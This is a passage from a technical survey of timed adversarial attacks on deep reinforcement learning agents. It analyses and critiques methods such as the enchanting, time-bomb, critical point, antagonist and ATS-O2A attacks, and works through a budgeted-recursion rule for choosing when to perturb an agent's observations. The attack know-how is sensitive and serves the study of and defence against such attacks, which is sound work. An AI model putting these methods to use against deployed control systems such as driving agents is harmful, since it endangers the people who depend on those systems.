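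The search requires a model of the game. Lin's team trained a neural network on video of the game to predict a future frame from the current one and a list of actions:

$$s^M_{t+H} = M(s_t, A_{t:t+H})$$

M is the network and A is the sequence of actions. To choose A, the adversary samples 2,000 action sequences, predicts the final frame for each, and ranks them by the distance between that frame and the target frame. It keeps the best 400, adjusts its sampling probabilities to favour the actions in them, and samples again. After five rounds, it uses the sequence whose predicted final frame is closest to the target.

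The adversary uses only the first action of this plan. After the victim moves and the real next frame arrives, the adversary plans again from that frame, so it can correct for a perturbation that failed. Replanning takes a lot of computation. If H is 40 and the network predicts one frame at a time, five rounds of 2,000 sequences require 400,000 predicted frames before the victim makes its first move.

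Lin and colleagues attacked from ten starting points across the episode, with plans of 1 to 120 steps. In Pong, Ms. Pacman and Qbert, the victim reached the target more than 70% of the time when the plan was shorter than about 40 steps. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the video model was less accurate. Better control over the agent might not have helped much, because the target was a recorded frame and matching it required the enemies to be in the same places.

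Lin's team don't report a baseline for the 70% figure, such as how often an unattacked agent came close enough to the target by itself. That rate could be high, because an Atari screen may change very little over five or ten frames.

The enchanting attack gives the adversary more control than the preference-gap rule, but it perturbs the observation at every step of the plan. A 40-step plan would take up only about 3% of a 1,250-step Pong game, so the attack can still be sparse over a whole episode. However, the method doesn't determine when to start the attack or which of the 40 perturbations the adversary could leave out.

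### Changing one observation to alter a later action

The enchanting attack needs the victim's network to compute its perturbations. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, the adversary has neither the network nor the training environment. It watches the victim play 500 episodes and trains a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network common in machine translation, to predict either the victim's next action or its next ten. The model's inputs are the victim's recent observations and actions and the current observation.

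The model correctly predicted 97% of a DQN agent's actions in Pong, whether it predicted one action or ten. When predicting ten actions, it was correct 82% of the time in Space Invaders and 83% in Cartpole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The adversary then uses FGSM or a similar method to compute a perturbation against its own model, and applies that perturbation to the victim.

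The researchers used the ten-action model for what they call a time-bomb attack. The adversary perturbs one observation and leaves all later ones clean, aiming to change the victim's action a chosen number of steps later. This can work because changing the victim's current action changes what it observes next, and so how it acts later. They give the example of an attacker who wants a truck loaded with explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, leaving the attacker time to get away.

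The experiments fall far short of the truck example. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 brightness levels out of 255. That is 300 times the change that Huang and colleagues used in many of their tests. Success rates were consistently above 70% only when the limit was above 0.7. The attack also counted as successful if the later action changed, even if the change did no harm, and the researchers note that sending the agent down a different path often hardly affected its score. They showed that one perturbation can have delayed effects, which a rule based only on the current decision ignores, but not that an adversary can find the one step where a delayed effect would do serious damage.

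They also noticed that their attacks became less effective the longer they ran. They suspect that the perturbed victim ends up in states that never occurred in the recordings, where the model predicts poorly. The recordings show only a good agent playing, so they contain hardly any examples of that agent in trouble.

### Timing sensor noise

In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) chose when to apply much cruder interference. They had physical jamming in mind and cite work showing that attacks on the radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras of a Tesla Model S are feasible. They set all the victim's inputs to zero, blurred them with a Gaussian filter, or added an FGSM perturbation of 0.3. The victims were DQN and A3C agents in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), collecting yellow bananas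 while avoiding blue ones (Banana Collector), and steering a small car (Donkey Car).

Their white-box rule is a variation on the preference gap. Each action i has a weight w_i, which starts at 1, and a score:

$$\frac{w_i\, e^{-Q(s_t,a_i)}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{-Q(s_t,a_k)}}$$

The adversary attacks if the highest score exceeds the lowest by more than a threshold. After each step, it multiplies each action's weight by e^(−ηQ), where η is a small constant and Q is the action's Q-value, so the weights of actions with high Q-values gradually shrink.

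The weights make the rule depend on past steps as well as the current one, which could be a problem in a long episode. With four actions and 1,000 steps, Yang and colleagues' formula sets η at about 0.053. If one action's Q-value averages 0.1 less than the other three over the first 500 steps, the weights alone then produce a gap of about 0.76, even when all four actions have become equally good. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for the original preference gap. With a similar threshold, the weighted rule would attack at nearly every step from then on. The regret bound they prove for the rule compares the weighted scores with those of the best single action, not with the best attack schedule.

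Their black-box adversary learns when to inject noise by an evolutionary method. It tries many random settings of its own parameters and moves towards the ones that earn it more reward. It sees the victim's observations, actions and rewards but has no access to the victim's network. These are the average rewards of the victims:

| Task and victim | No attack | Random steps | Preference gap | Weighted rule | Evolved adversary |
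|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Reacher, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Banana Collector, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Banana Collector, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Donkey Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Donkey Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The evolved adversary did about as well as the preference gap without needing the victim's Q-values or action probabilities. It might have done better with a different reward. Yang's team define its reward as the negative of the absolute value of the victim's reward. Taken literally, that definition makes the adversary lose a point whenever the victim picks up a banana, whether blue or yellow.

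The column for random steps is useful because Lin's team made no such comparison, but the comparison is probably unfair. The random attack could perturb at most 40 steps per episode, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many steps the other attacks used. They say they took the figure of 40 from Lin's paper, where it is the length of a plan in the enchanting attack, not a limit on timed attacks. If the weighted rule attacked several hundred steps, much of its advantage came from attacking more often.

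### The critical point attack

Sun and colleagues went back to subtle perturbations and tried to use as few as possible. They considered the enchanting attack unreliable because it is hard to predict and control an agent over a long period. Their critical point attack looks only two or three steps ahead.

The adversary first trains a prediction model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For the Atari games, Sun's team had it predict the console's memory contents, because they needed quantities such as the ball's position, which can't be read directly from an image. In the TORCS driving simulator, the model predicted the car's sensor readings. The adversary also needs the victim's policy to predict how the victim will act after the attack.

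A person then writes a damage function T(s), which measures how bad a state is for the victim. At each time step t, the adversary does the following:

1. It predicts the state M steps later if it leaves the victim alone.
2. It lists every possible sequence of N actions, where N is at most M.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the state at step t+M if the victim takes those N actions and then follows its normal policy.
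4. It computes the damage score for each sequence:

$$\mathrm{DAM} = \left|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})\right|$$

Here s′ is the predicted state after the attack and s is the predicted state without it. If a sequence scores above a threshold Δ, the adversary perturbs the next N observations with Carlini and Wagner's method so that the victim takes those actions. Otherwise it waits one step and starts again.

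In one TORCS example, no steering angle at step 36 produced a high enough score, so the adversary waited. At step 64 the model predicted that one angle would put the car far from the centre of the road by step 67, and the adversary attacked.

This is still a threshold rule, but the threshold, Δ, applies to a predicted consequence instead of the victim's confidence. The adversary attacks at the first step that passes Δ, even if a better opportunity is coming. If Δ is too low, the adversary attacks when little is at stake, and if it is too high, the adversary may never attack. Values from 9 to 56 worked in Pong and from 23 to 43 in Breakout. Sun and colleagues write that the adversary picks the most damaging sequence of actions, but in their pseudocode it takes the first one that passes the threshold.

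Listing every sequence is practical only if N is small. Pong has six actions, so two steps give 36 sequences. The TORCS experiments used 200 steering angles, which give 40,000 sequences for two steps and 8 million for three.

For Pong and Breakout, T(s) is the distance between the ball and the paddle multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the agent's edge of the screen. Two attacked steps were enough to make the paddle miss. For TORCS, T(s) is the car's distance from the centre of the road, and one wrong steering command was enough to make it crash. Sun's team had first tried measuring damage by the victim's reward, but their predictions of it became inaccurate as they looked further ahead.

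The absolute value in the damage score is a small flaw, because an attack that brings a badly placed car back to the centre of the road can score as highly as one that sends a well-placed car towards the edge. This is probably rare with a competent driver.

To check the predictions in TORCS, they took a single drive by a DDPG agent and predicted, for every step and steering angle, whether the car would stay within a safe distance of the centre. They then carried out the attacks in the simulator from the same starting conditions. Their predictions of the critical moments were 81.5% accurate. However, neighbouring steps and nearly identical angles usually have the same result, so one drive contains far fewer independent tests than combinations of step and angle. They also don't state how many of the attacks were harmless. If 80% of them were, a model that always predicted "safe" would have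 been 80% accurate.

### Why the damage score chose corners

In TORCS, the preference gap had led the adversary to attack on straight road. In the drive that Sun and colleagues plot, the preference gap was high from about step 65 to 95, when the car was going straight, whereas the damage score was high from about step 105 to 135, when the car was close to a corner.

The agent's reward helps to explain the difference:

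$$r_t = v\cos\alpha - v\,d$$

Here v is the car's speed, α is its angle to the road and d is its distance from the centre. Both terms are multiplied by speed, so drifting 0.1 further from the centre reduces the reward by 10 per step at a speed of 100, but by only 5 at a speed of 50. A racing car is usually fastest on a straight, so even a slightly worse steering angle reduces the reward a lot there, although the car can recover from it. The damage function measures only how far the car is from the centre a few steps later, not the reward, so it was highest near a corner.

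Raising the threshold on the preference gap would not have solved the problem, because the adversary would first have stopped attacking at the steps with the weakest preferences, and on this road those were probably in the corners. To attack in the corners, it had to attack along the straights as well. It needed 80 steps, or 20% of a 400-step episode, to do as much damage as the critical point attack did with one.

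In Pong and Breakout, the two measures rose and fell at similar times, so an adversary has less to gain from prediction in these games than in TORCS.

### The antagonist attack

The critical point attack needs a damage function, and someone who understands the task has to write it. Sun's team designed the antagonist attack to avoid this. They train a second agent, the antagonist, by reinforcement learning. At each step it observes the state and outputs two things:

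$$u^{adv}(s_t) = (p_t, a'_t)$$

If p_t is above 0.5, the adversary perturbs the observation so that the victim takes action a′_t. Otherwise, the victim acts normally. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, so it learns to attack whenever doing so lowers the victim's total reward, even if the loss comes many steps later. This method doesn't require choosing a prediction horizon M or a damage threshold Δ.

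A counter enforces the attack budget. After N attacks in an episode, the adversary ignores any further signal from the antagonist to attack. A threshold on the preference gap doesn't guarantee that the adversary stays within its budget.

The counter also makes learning harder. The antagonist's only input is the state, which doesn't include how many attacks remain. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) uses almost the same design against driving agents but adds this number to the adversary's input. The paper also reports that a tight limit can make training unstable, because the adversary gets few chances to explore. With N at 1, it can try only one attack per episode. An untrained antagonist probably also uses up its attacks early. If p_t is above 0.5 about half the time, three attacks last about six steps, and the antagonist learns little about attacking later in the episode.

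In Pong and Breakout, the antagonist needed three steps to defeat the victim, while the critical point attack needed two. The antagonist could in principle have learned the same two-step attack, so its training evidently did not find the best schedule. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the antagonist having to explore without any knowledge of the game.

They also tested the antagonist on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the actions are continuous. They trained antagonists with limits from one to five attacks and looked for the smallest number that significantly reduced the victim's reward:

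| Task | Attacked steps needed |
|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1 |
| InvertedPendulum (pole balanced on a cart) | 2 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 3 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 5 |

A step in MuJoCo takes about 4 milliseconds, so even five attacks last only 20 milliseconds. HalfCheetah probably needed the most attacks because its episode continues after a fall, so the agent may be able to recover. In the standard versions of the other three tasks, the episode ends as soon as the robot or pole falls, and the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards.

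This also makes it hard to tell how much the antagonist learned about timing. One violent movement might topple a one-legged robot at almost any moment, and Sun's team don't compare the antagonist with an attack that causes the same kind of action at a random step. They showed that very few perturbations can be enough in these tasks, but the choice of action may have mattered more than the choice of step, especially in Hopper.

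Three years later, Yu, Chen and Lin (2023) wrote in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents* that all existing methods relied on human-designed heuristics to define the key steps. This fairly describes the critical point attack, which uses a handwritten damage function, but overlooks the antagonist, which uses the victim's reward to learn when to attack.

### How many steps the new attacks save

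Sun and colleagues contrast the one or two steps their attack needs with the 25% of steps that they say Lin's rule needed "to attack the same applications". But the 25% was an average over five Atari games, which included Pong but not Breakout or TORCS. When Sun and colleagues reran Lin's rule, it matched the critical point attack at an attack rate of 9.0% in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, which they also report as six steps and five steps.

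Those small counts for the Atari games appear to be per life, or per point in Pong. If six steps are 9.0% of the total in Pong, the total is about 67 steps, which is far too short for a game but plausible for a single point. In Breakout, five steps at 4.5% give a total of about 111. Five lives of that length make a game of about 556 steps, close to the average of 535 frames that Qu and colleagues reported. Sun's team also says that the antagonist's three steps are for "one life cycle".

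Multiplying by 21 points in Pong and five lives in Breakout gives a rough total for a complete defeat:

| Attack | Pong, per point | Pong, whole game | Breakout, per life | Breakout, whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap | 6 | 126 | 5 | 25 |
| Antagonist | 3 | 63 | 3 | 15 |
| Critical point | 2 | 42 | 2 | 10 |

By this count, the critical point attack needs a third as many steps as the preference gap method in Pong and two-fifths as many in Breakout. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than a fall from 25% of an episode to two steps. Sun and colleagues also compare their results with the roughly 120 frames per episode that Kos and Song attacked in Pong, but the critical point attack would still need 42 per game.

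In Breakout, Qu and colleagues may have found a sparser attack than Sun's team did. They needed only six frames per game and no prediction model, but the results are not directly comparable because Qu and colleagues attacked a DQN agent and Sun's team attacked an A3C agent.

The reduction is much larger in TORCS, where the number of attacked steps fell from 80 to one. A crash ends the drive, so the adversary needs to succeed only once, and the number of attacked steps per episode is the right measure.

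An attack with so few steps depends on every perturbation working. Sun and colleagues assume that Carlini and Wagner's method always produces the action they want. If it worked 90% of the time, both steps of a two-step attack would succeed only 81% of the time, whereas an attack that perturbs six steps can probably still succeed if one perturbation fails. They describe the perturbation method for networks that output action probabilities, but don't explain how they made a DDPG agent, which outputs a single number, choose a particular steering angle. They also don't report how large the perturbations were.

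### The cost of preparation

A preference-gap rule needs no training. Yang's weighted rule needs a few warm-up episodes, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The attacks by Sun's team need far more preparation than either.

The researchers trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames and tested it on another 5 million. Twenty million frames are almost four days of play at 60 frames a second, or would be 50,000 episodes in TORCS at 400 steps each. For MuJoCo, they trained the antagonists for 8 million frames, which is nearly nine hours of simulated movement at 4 milliseconds a step. The attacks themselves last at most 20 milliseconds. If each of the five attack limits needed its own antagonist, training took 40 million frames for each robot.

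The prediction model also required unusual access, because Sun and colleagues collected its training frames while the victim was being trained, which few real adversaries could do. This made sense for an experiment, because an agent in training makes many mistakes and the data therefore includes many bad states. A model trained on recordings of a finished agent would probably predict worst in the states that an attack leads to, which is the weakness that the time-bomb researchers noticed. The antagonist needs no recordings, but it has to run thousands of practice episodes against the victim and observe the reward each time.

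The critical point attack also takes a lot of computation once the model is ready. In TORCS, the adversary tries 200 steering angles at each time step and predicts three states for each angle, which takes 600 evaluations of the prediction model. It also evaluates the victim's policy about 400 times to find out how the victim would act after the attacked step. The total is about 1,000 evaluations per time step, even when the adversary decides to wait. The survey's figure of one network evaluation per step is right for the antagonist's decision but much too low for the critical point attack. A computer can run many of these evaluations in parallel, but an adversary with little computing power would be better off with the preference gap.

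Prediction may also fail in environments with more randomness. The model outputs a single next state, which suits Pong because the ball follows a predictable path. The enchanting attack did badly in games with random enemies, and the critical point attack could too, although it has to predict only two or three steps instead of 40.

An adversary can reuse its preparation for many attacks, provided the victim stays the same. If the victim's owner retrains it, the antagonist may need retraining too, because it learned when that particular victim was vulnerable. The prediction model describes the environment, not the victim, so the adversary could reuse it with the victim's new policy, if it can obtain that policy.

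## 2019 to 2023: timing as an optimisation problem

The critical point attack strikes at the first step whose predicted damage passes a threshold, even if a later attack would do more damage. To decide whether to wait, an adversary has to compare the damage it can do now with the damage it could do later. Reinforcement learning is designed to solve this kind of problem, and from 2019 researchers began to apply it to the adversary's task. The best-known results are about perturbing every step, but a method from older work on planning extends them to a limited number of attacks.

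### The victim as part of the environment

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, pointed out that the adversary faces an MDP too. Its state s is the true state of the game. Its action is the altered state s̄ that it shows the victim, which must lie within a distance ε of s. The victim picks an action based on s̄, the environment responds, and the adversary receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. To the adversary, the victim and the environment form a single system with transition probabilities

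$$\bar P(s' \mid s, \bar s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

An adversary that knows the victim's policy π, the environment's dynamics P and the rewards can solve this MDP by standard methods. One that knows none of them can learn by trial and error from the states and rewards it observes.

The difficulty is that each of the adversary's actions is an entire altered observation. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere reduced the image to four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle, and let the adversary shift one of them by a single pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the adversary cut the victim's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they compared a learned attack with a gradient-based one that tries to make the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value. With ε at 0.05,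 the learned attack reduced a DQN agent's performance by 49.9% on average, compared with 14.5% for the gradient-based attack.

They also used the preference gap to train their adversary. During training, the adversary sometimes mixes a gradient-based perturbation into its random exploration, and gives the perturbation more weight when the gap is large. The gap affects only this exploration and does not determine when the adversary attacks. In MountainCar, the victim averaged −103.4 without an attack, −163.2 against an adversary trained with random exploration alone, and −173.6 against one trained with the mixture.

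In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the critical point attack) greatly reduced the number of values the adversary has to learn to choose. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so a change in its action probabilities involves at most 18 numbers, while a change to its input image involves thousands. They therefore split the adversary into a "director", which learns which way to shift the probabilities, and an "actor", which computes a perturbation that pushes them as far in that direction as ε allows. They proved that some optimal attack always pushes as far as it can, so the director has to learn only the direction. Their adversary needs access to the victim's network but doesn't need to know the environment's dynamics.

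Both papers criticise attacks that compute each perturbation without regard to what happens next. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* calls such attacks "myopic" and gives an example in which a myopic adversary only stops the victim from taking the best action at each step, while the strongest adversary leads it into a trap.

However, neither paper is about timing. The "budget" in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* is the size ε of each perturbation, and both methods estimate the most damage an adversary can do with no limit on the number of attacked steps. The true optimum is a useful upper bound on the damage from any sparse attack with the same ε, because the adversary can leave an observation unchanged by choosing s̄ = s. But the adversary gains nothing by leaving a step unperturbed when a perturbation there would do no damage, so the steps it perturbs do not show which ones mattered.

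### Why only the attacked steps count

The identity for an attack's total cost, which counts only the attacked steps, takes a few lines to derive. Suppose an attacked episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the victim takes actions ã₀, ã₁, ã₂. Let V, Q and A be the victim's normal values and advantages, calculated as if nobody attacked it. Then

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - V(s_0) = \sum_t \gamma^t\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

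because every V on the right except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and V is zero once the episode has ended. Given the state and action at step t, the average of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) is by definition Q(s_t, ã_t), so the bracket averages A(s_t, ã_t). That average is zero wherever the victim's input is unaltered, which leaves only the attacked steps:

$$\text{expected loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}\left[\sum_{t:\,b_t = 1} \gamma^t A(s_t, \tilde a_t)\right]$$

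The average is over episodes played under attack, while the advantages are those of the undisturbed victim. An adversary therefore can't add up the largest losses from a recording of a normal game, because after the first attack another wrong action may reduce the victim's return far more than it would have in the recording, or not at all.

The identity also shows how much a limit on the number of attacks protects the victim. Russo and Proutiere proved that an attack on every step costs at most

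$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\big(R + \gamma \lVert V \rVert_\infty\big)$$

where α is the most that a perturbation within ε can shift the action probabilities, R is the size of the largest reward and ‖V‖∞ is the largest value of any state. Applying their argument to a single attacked step gives the same expression without the division by 1 − γ, so K attacks cost at most K times that amount. With γ at 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the bound by 100, so the bound for ten attacks is a tenth of the bound for an unlimited number. This says little about a DQN agent, because α is 1 if a perturbation can change its action at all, and both bounds are then very loose.

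### A recursion for a limited number of attacks

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the attacker's task as an optimal control problem in which the attacker may use only a predefined set of stealthy manipulations. A limit on the number of attacks fits this description if the state includes the number of attacks left. When none are left, the only option in the set is to do nothing.

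Mannor, Mebel and Xu had used this device for a different purpose in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012). They wanted to plan for an environment that might behave worse than expected, without assuming that everything would go wrong at once, so they set a fixed limit on how many times it could deviate from its normal behaviour. They solved the problem as a game between the planner and a hostile "Nature" that knows how many deviations remain.

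The problem is simpler when the victim's policy is fixed, because only the adversary has a choice to make. Let G_t(s, k) be the largest expected loss that the adversary can cause from step t onwards, in state s with k attacks left. It is zero if k is zero or the episode is over. Assume for simplicity that the victim always takes the same action a in a given state. Then

$$G_t(s,k) = \max\begin{cases} \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_{t+1}(s',k) \mid a\right] & \text{(wait)} \\[4pt] \max_{\tilde a}\left\{-A(s,\tilde a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_{t+1}(s',k-1) \mid \tilde a\right]\right\} & \text{(attack)} \end{cases}$$

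where ã can be any action that some perturbation within the size limit produces. If the adversary waits, it still has k attacks at the next step. If it attacks, the victim immediately loses −A(s, ã) in expected return, and the adversary continues with k − 1 attacks from wherever the wrong action leads. Starting at the last step and working backwards gives the best decision for every state and every remaining budget.

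Rearranging the comparison gives the timing rule. The adversary should attack if, for some ã,

$$-A(s,\tilde a) \;>\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_{t+1}(s',k) \mid a\right] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_{t+1}(s',k-1) \mid \tilde a\right]$$

The left side is the loss caused by attacking now. The right side is the value of saving the attack, which is the damage k attacks could still do if the adversary waits, minus the damage the other k − 1 could do if it attacks now. With one attack left, the last term is zero, and the adversary should attack if the loss now is greater than what it can expect from its best later opportunity.

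This is still a threshold, but unlike the fixed thresholds on value, confidence or predicted damage, it changes with the state, the time and the remaining budget. Near the end of an episode, an unused attack is worth almost nothing, so even a small loss justifies using it. Early in an episode, with one attack left and several good opportunities ahead, the threshold is high.

The recursion also avoids searching through schedules. With 10 attacks, it needs only 11 values for each state and time step, one for each remaining budget from 0 to 10. Mannor and colleagues give an algorithm for their version whose running time grows in proportion to the budget. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same construction as stacked copies of the original problem. Each deviation moves the process to the next copy, and the process is "stuck" in the last copy when the budget has run out.

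The recursion produces a rule that responds to events, not a list of steps fixed in advance. Mannor and colleagues give the example of an action that leads at random to one of two states, when only one deviation is allowed. If Nature can wait, it deviates in whichever state occurs, but if it must commit beforehand, it may pick the wrong one. Committing beforehand also makes their planning problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution in general, unless P = NP. Both results concern a planner that is also choosing its own policy, so they do not prove that scheduling attacks on a fixed victim is equally hard.

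### Two illustrations

The following examples are invented, and ignore discounting. In the first, the adversary has one attack. The victim passes through state A and then state B:

| State | Preference gap | Loss from the worst action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 10 |

An adversary that attacks when the preference gap is at least 0.5 uses its attack in state A and causes a loss of 1. An adversary using the recursion works backwards from state B, where an attack causes a loss of 10, so it waits in state A and attacks in state B. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 wouldn't help the first adversary, because state A would still meet the threshold and comes before state B.

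The gap can be as small as 0.20 even in a dangerous state. For example, if five of the victim's six actions are equally good and the sixth causes a crash, a sensible policy gives each of the five a probability of 0.2 and the sixth 0. The gap is then 0.20, however bad the crash is.

Waiting is the right choice only if the victim is likely enough to reach state B. If it does so in 5% of episodes, saving the attack for state B has an expected value of 0.5, and the adversary should attack in state A instead.

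In the second example, the adversary has two attacks and the episode has four steps. Wrong actions at steps 1 and 2 cost 10 if the victim takes both, but nothing if it takes only one, because it can recover from a single mistake. A wrong action at step 3 or step 4 costs 1 by itself. Measured one at a time, steps 3 and 4 are the only ones that matter, and attacking them costs the victim 2. The recursion finds the better schedule:

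| Situation | Attacks left | Total loss if it attacks now | Total loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3, after no attacks | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Step 2, after no attack at step 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Step 2, after an attack at step 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Each total assumes that the adversary chooses well afterwards. At step 1 the attack causes no loss by itself, but the value of saving it for later is 2 − 10 = −8. Since 0 is greater than −8, the adversary should attack. With a budget of one attack, it should not attack at step 1 or step 2, so the best schedule for two attacks does not contain the best schedule for one.

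The advantage identity gives the same total. The wrong action at step 2 has an advantage of zero in a normal episode, but −10 after an attack at step 1. The critical point attack could also find this pair, because it tries sequences of actions, but only if the adversary looks at least two actions ahead.

### Spreading a budget over a look-ahead window

Computing the recursion exactly is practical only when there are few states, so researchers have tried approximations for larger problems. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) limited the total size of the perturbations over several steps. They altered the victim's actions directly instead of its observations, as someone with control over a robot's motors could.

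Their look-ahead attack has a separate budget B for each successive window of H steps. At each step, the adversary runs a copy of the victim in a copy of the environment to the end of the window and uses gradients to compute a harmful change to each action. It shrinks these changes until their combined size fits the budget, applies only the first one, and plans again at the next step with the remaining budget for the rest of the window.

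How the adversary shrinks the changes to fit the budget determines whether the attack is sparse. Suppose the five changes have sizes 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the budget is 3. If the budget limits the sum of the sizes, the adversary subtracts 1 from each and sets negative results to zero. This leaves 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three of the steps need no attack. If the budget instead limits the square root of the sum of squares, the adversary scales all five down by the same factor and attacks at every step. Lee and colleagues tested both versions, but both budgets limit size, and they compare attacks by total size rather than by the number of steps altered.

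Their main test used a PPO agent in Lunar Lander, which has to land a spacecraft with its engines. They compared the look-ahead attack with a myopic one that could use B/H at every step. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack succeeded. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did severe damage. The difference shrank at larger budgets, where both attacks came close to the maximum possible damage. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened the attacks. The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger in a walking task and three MuJoCo tasks.

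The comparison is fair in that the attacks have the same total size, and it shows that distributing an attack unevenly over time does more damage. But the look-ahead adversary has an unrealistic advantage. Its copy of the environment uses the same random seed as the real one, so it can foresee random events.

The adversary also evaluates later opportunities only along the path the victim would take without an attack, because the copy in the pseudocode moves forward using the victim's normal actions rather than the altered ones. In the second illustration, it would see no reason to attack at step 1. Replanning after each step accounts for deviations that have already happened, but not for those that an attack could cause.

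### Learning only when to attack

Another approach fixes the adversary that generates the perturbations and learns only when to apply them. Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did this in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* for continuous control, where the preference gap has no clear meaning. Their Tentative Frame Attack chooses frames using a strategy that they derived from a theoretical framework for finding the optimal frames and trained through interaction with the victim.

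Their most surprising claim is that the timed attack did more damage than the same kind of attack on every frame. This would be impossible if the perturbations were optimal, since an optimal adversary can always leave a frame alone. But if a fixed adversary pushes the victim away from its preferred action without considering the consequences, some of its perturbations will accidentally help the victim, for example by undoing an earlier error. Leaving those out makes the attack both sparser and stronger. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a related criticism of earlier attacks, both timed and untimed, which usually ignored the environment's dynamics and so could miss the worst case.

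The claim is therefore more about how much damage an attack does than about how few time steps it uses. It shows that attacking at every time step does not always do the most damage, although it is usually treated as the maximum in plots of return against attack rate.

Li and colleagues developed Deep-Attack because they objected to hand-set thresholds. Its adversary is a DQN that chooses between two actions at each step, "None" and "Attack". This choice is far easier to learn than picking an altered image, and easier than choosing both a moment and a wrong action, as the antagonist attack does. They defined short-term and long-term rewards for the adversary and tested it on five Atari games.

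For Pong they report attack rates of 56%, 15% and 4%. The lowest is close to the rate of the critical point attack, which attacks at two steps per point, or about 3% of steps. A learned yes-or-no decision can evidently be about as sparse as one that relies on a prediction model and a handwritten damage function. But sparseness alone does not make an attack good. An adversary with no hard limit on its attacks also has to learn from its rewards how much an extra attack is worth.

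### ATS-O2A

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ATS-O2A*, a paper that shares two authors with Deep-Attack, went back to a threshold but added two checks on the consequences. The timing function is

$$C(t) = \alpha(\pi_{\max} - \pi_{\min}) + \beta(\pi_{\max} - \bar\pi)$$

Here the three π terms are the largest, smallest and average action probabilities, and α and β add up to 1. The researchers set both to 0.5. For DQN agents, they used the softmax of the Q-values as the action probabilities.

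The second term adds little when the smallest probability is close to zero. Since the probabilities add up to 1, their average over m actions is always 1/m, so in this case C(t) is almost exactly the preference gap minus 1/(2m). It selects almost the same steps as the preference gap would with a threshold 1/(2m) higher. The researchers set a separate threshold for each game so that about the top 20% of steps would pass. The thresholds ranged from 0.016 in Pong to 0.13 in Breakout, another sign that no single value suits every agent.

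The first check cancels attacks that seem to have no lasting effect. The adversary compares the action the victim would take next after its normal action with the one it would take after the wrong action. If they are the same, it cancels the attack. This comparison covers only one step ahead and can be misleading. A Pong agent that should move up for several frames will probably choose "up" again after one wrong move, so the adversary cancels the attack, even though several wrong moves in a row would lose the point. In the pseudocode, the adversary also executes both actions before deciding, which works only in a simulator it can rewind.

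The other addition is a network that chooses which wrong action to induce. The researchers trained it to play the game with all rewards reversed, so in Pong it learns to lose by 21 points. Its choices are a better guide to long-term damage than the victim's least preferred action, but they can depend on the network also controlling the next step. In a sparse attack the victim regains control immediately, so the most damaging action is the one with the lowest advantage under the victim's own policy.

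The tests covered DQN and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout, Qbert, Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders. With FGSM perturbations, ATS-O2A reached a lower return than the preference gap in five of the ten cases and a higher one in three, with two ties. The attacks used different numbers of steps, so the researchers judged them mainly by a combined score:

$$F = \tfrac12\left(\text{success rate} - \text{attack rate} + \text{share of return lost}\right)$$

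ATS-O2A had the highest score in most cases. But an attack that perturbs 5% of the steps with complete success and destroys 35% of the return scores 0.65 on F, the same as one that perturbs 65% of the steps and destroys 95% of the return.

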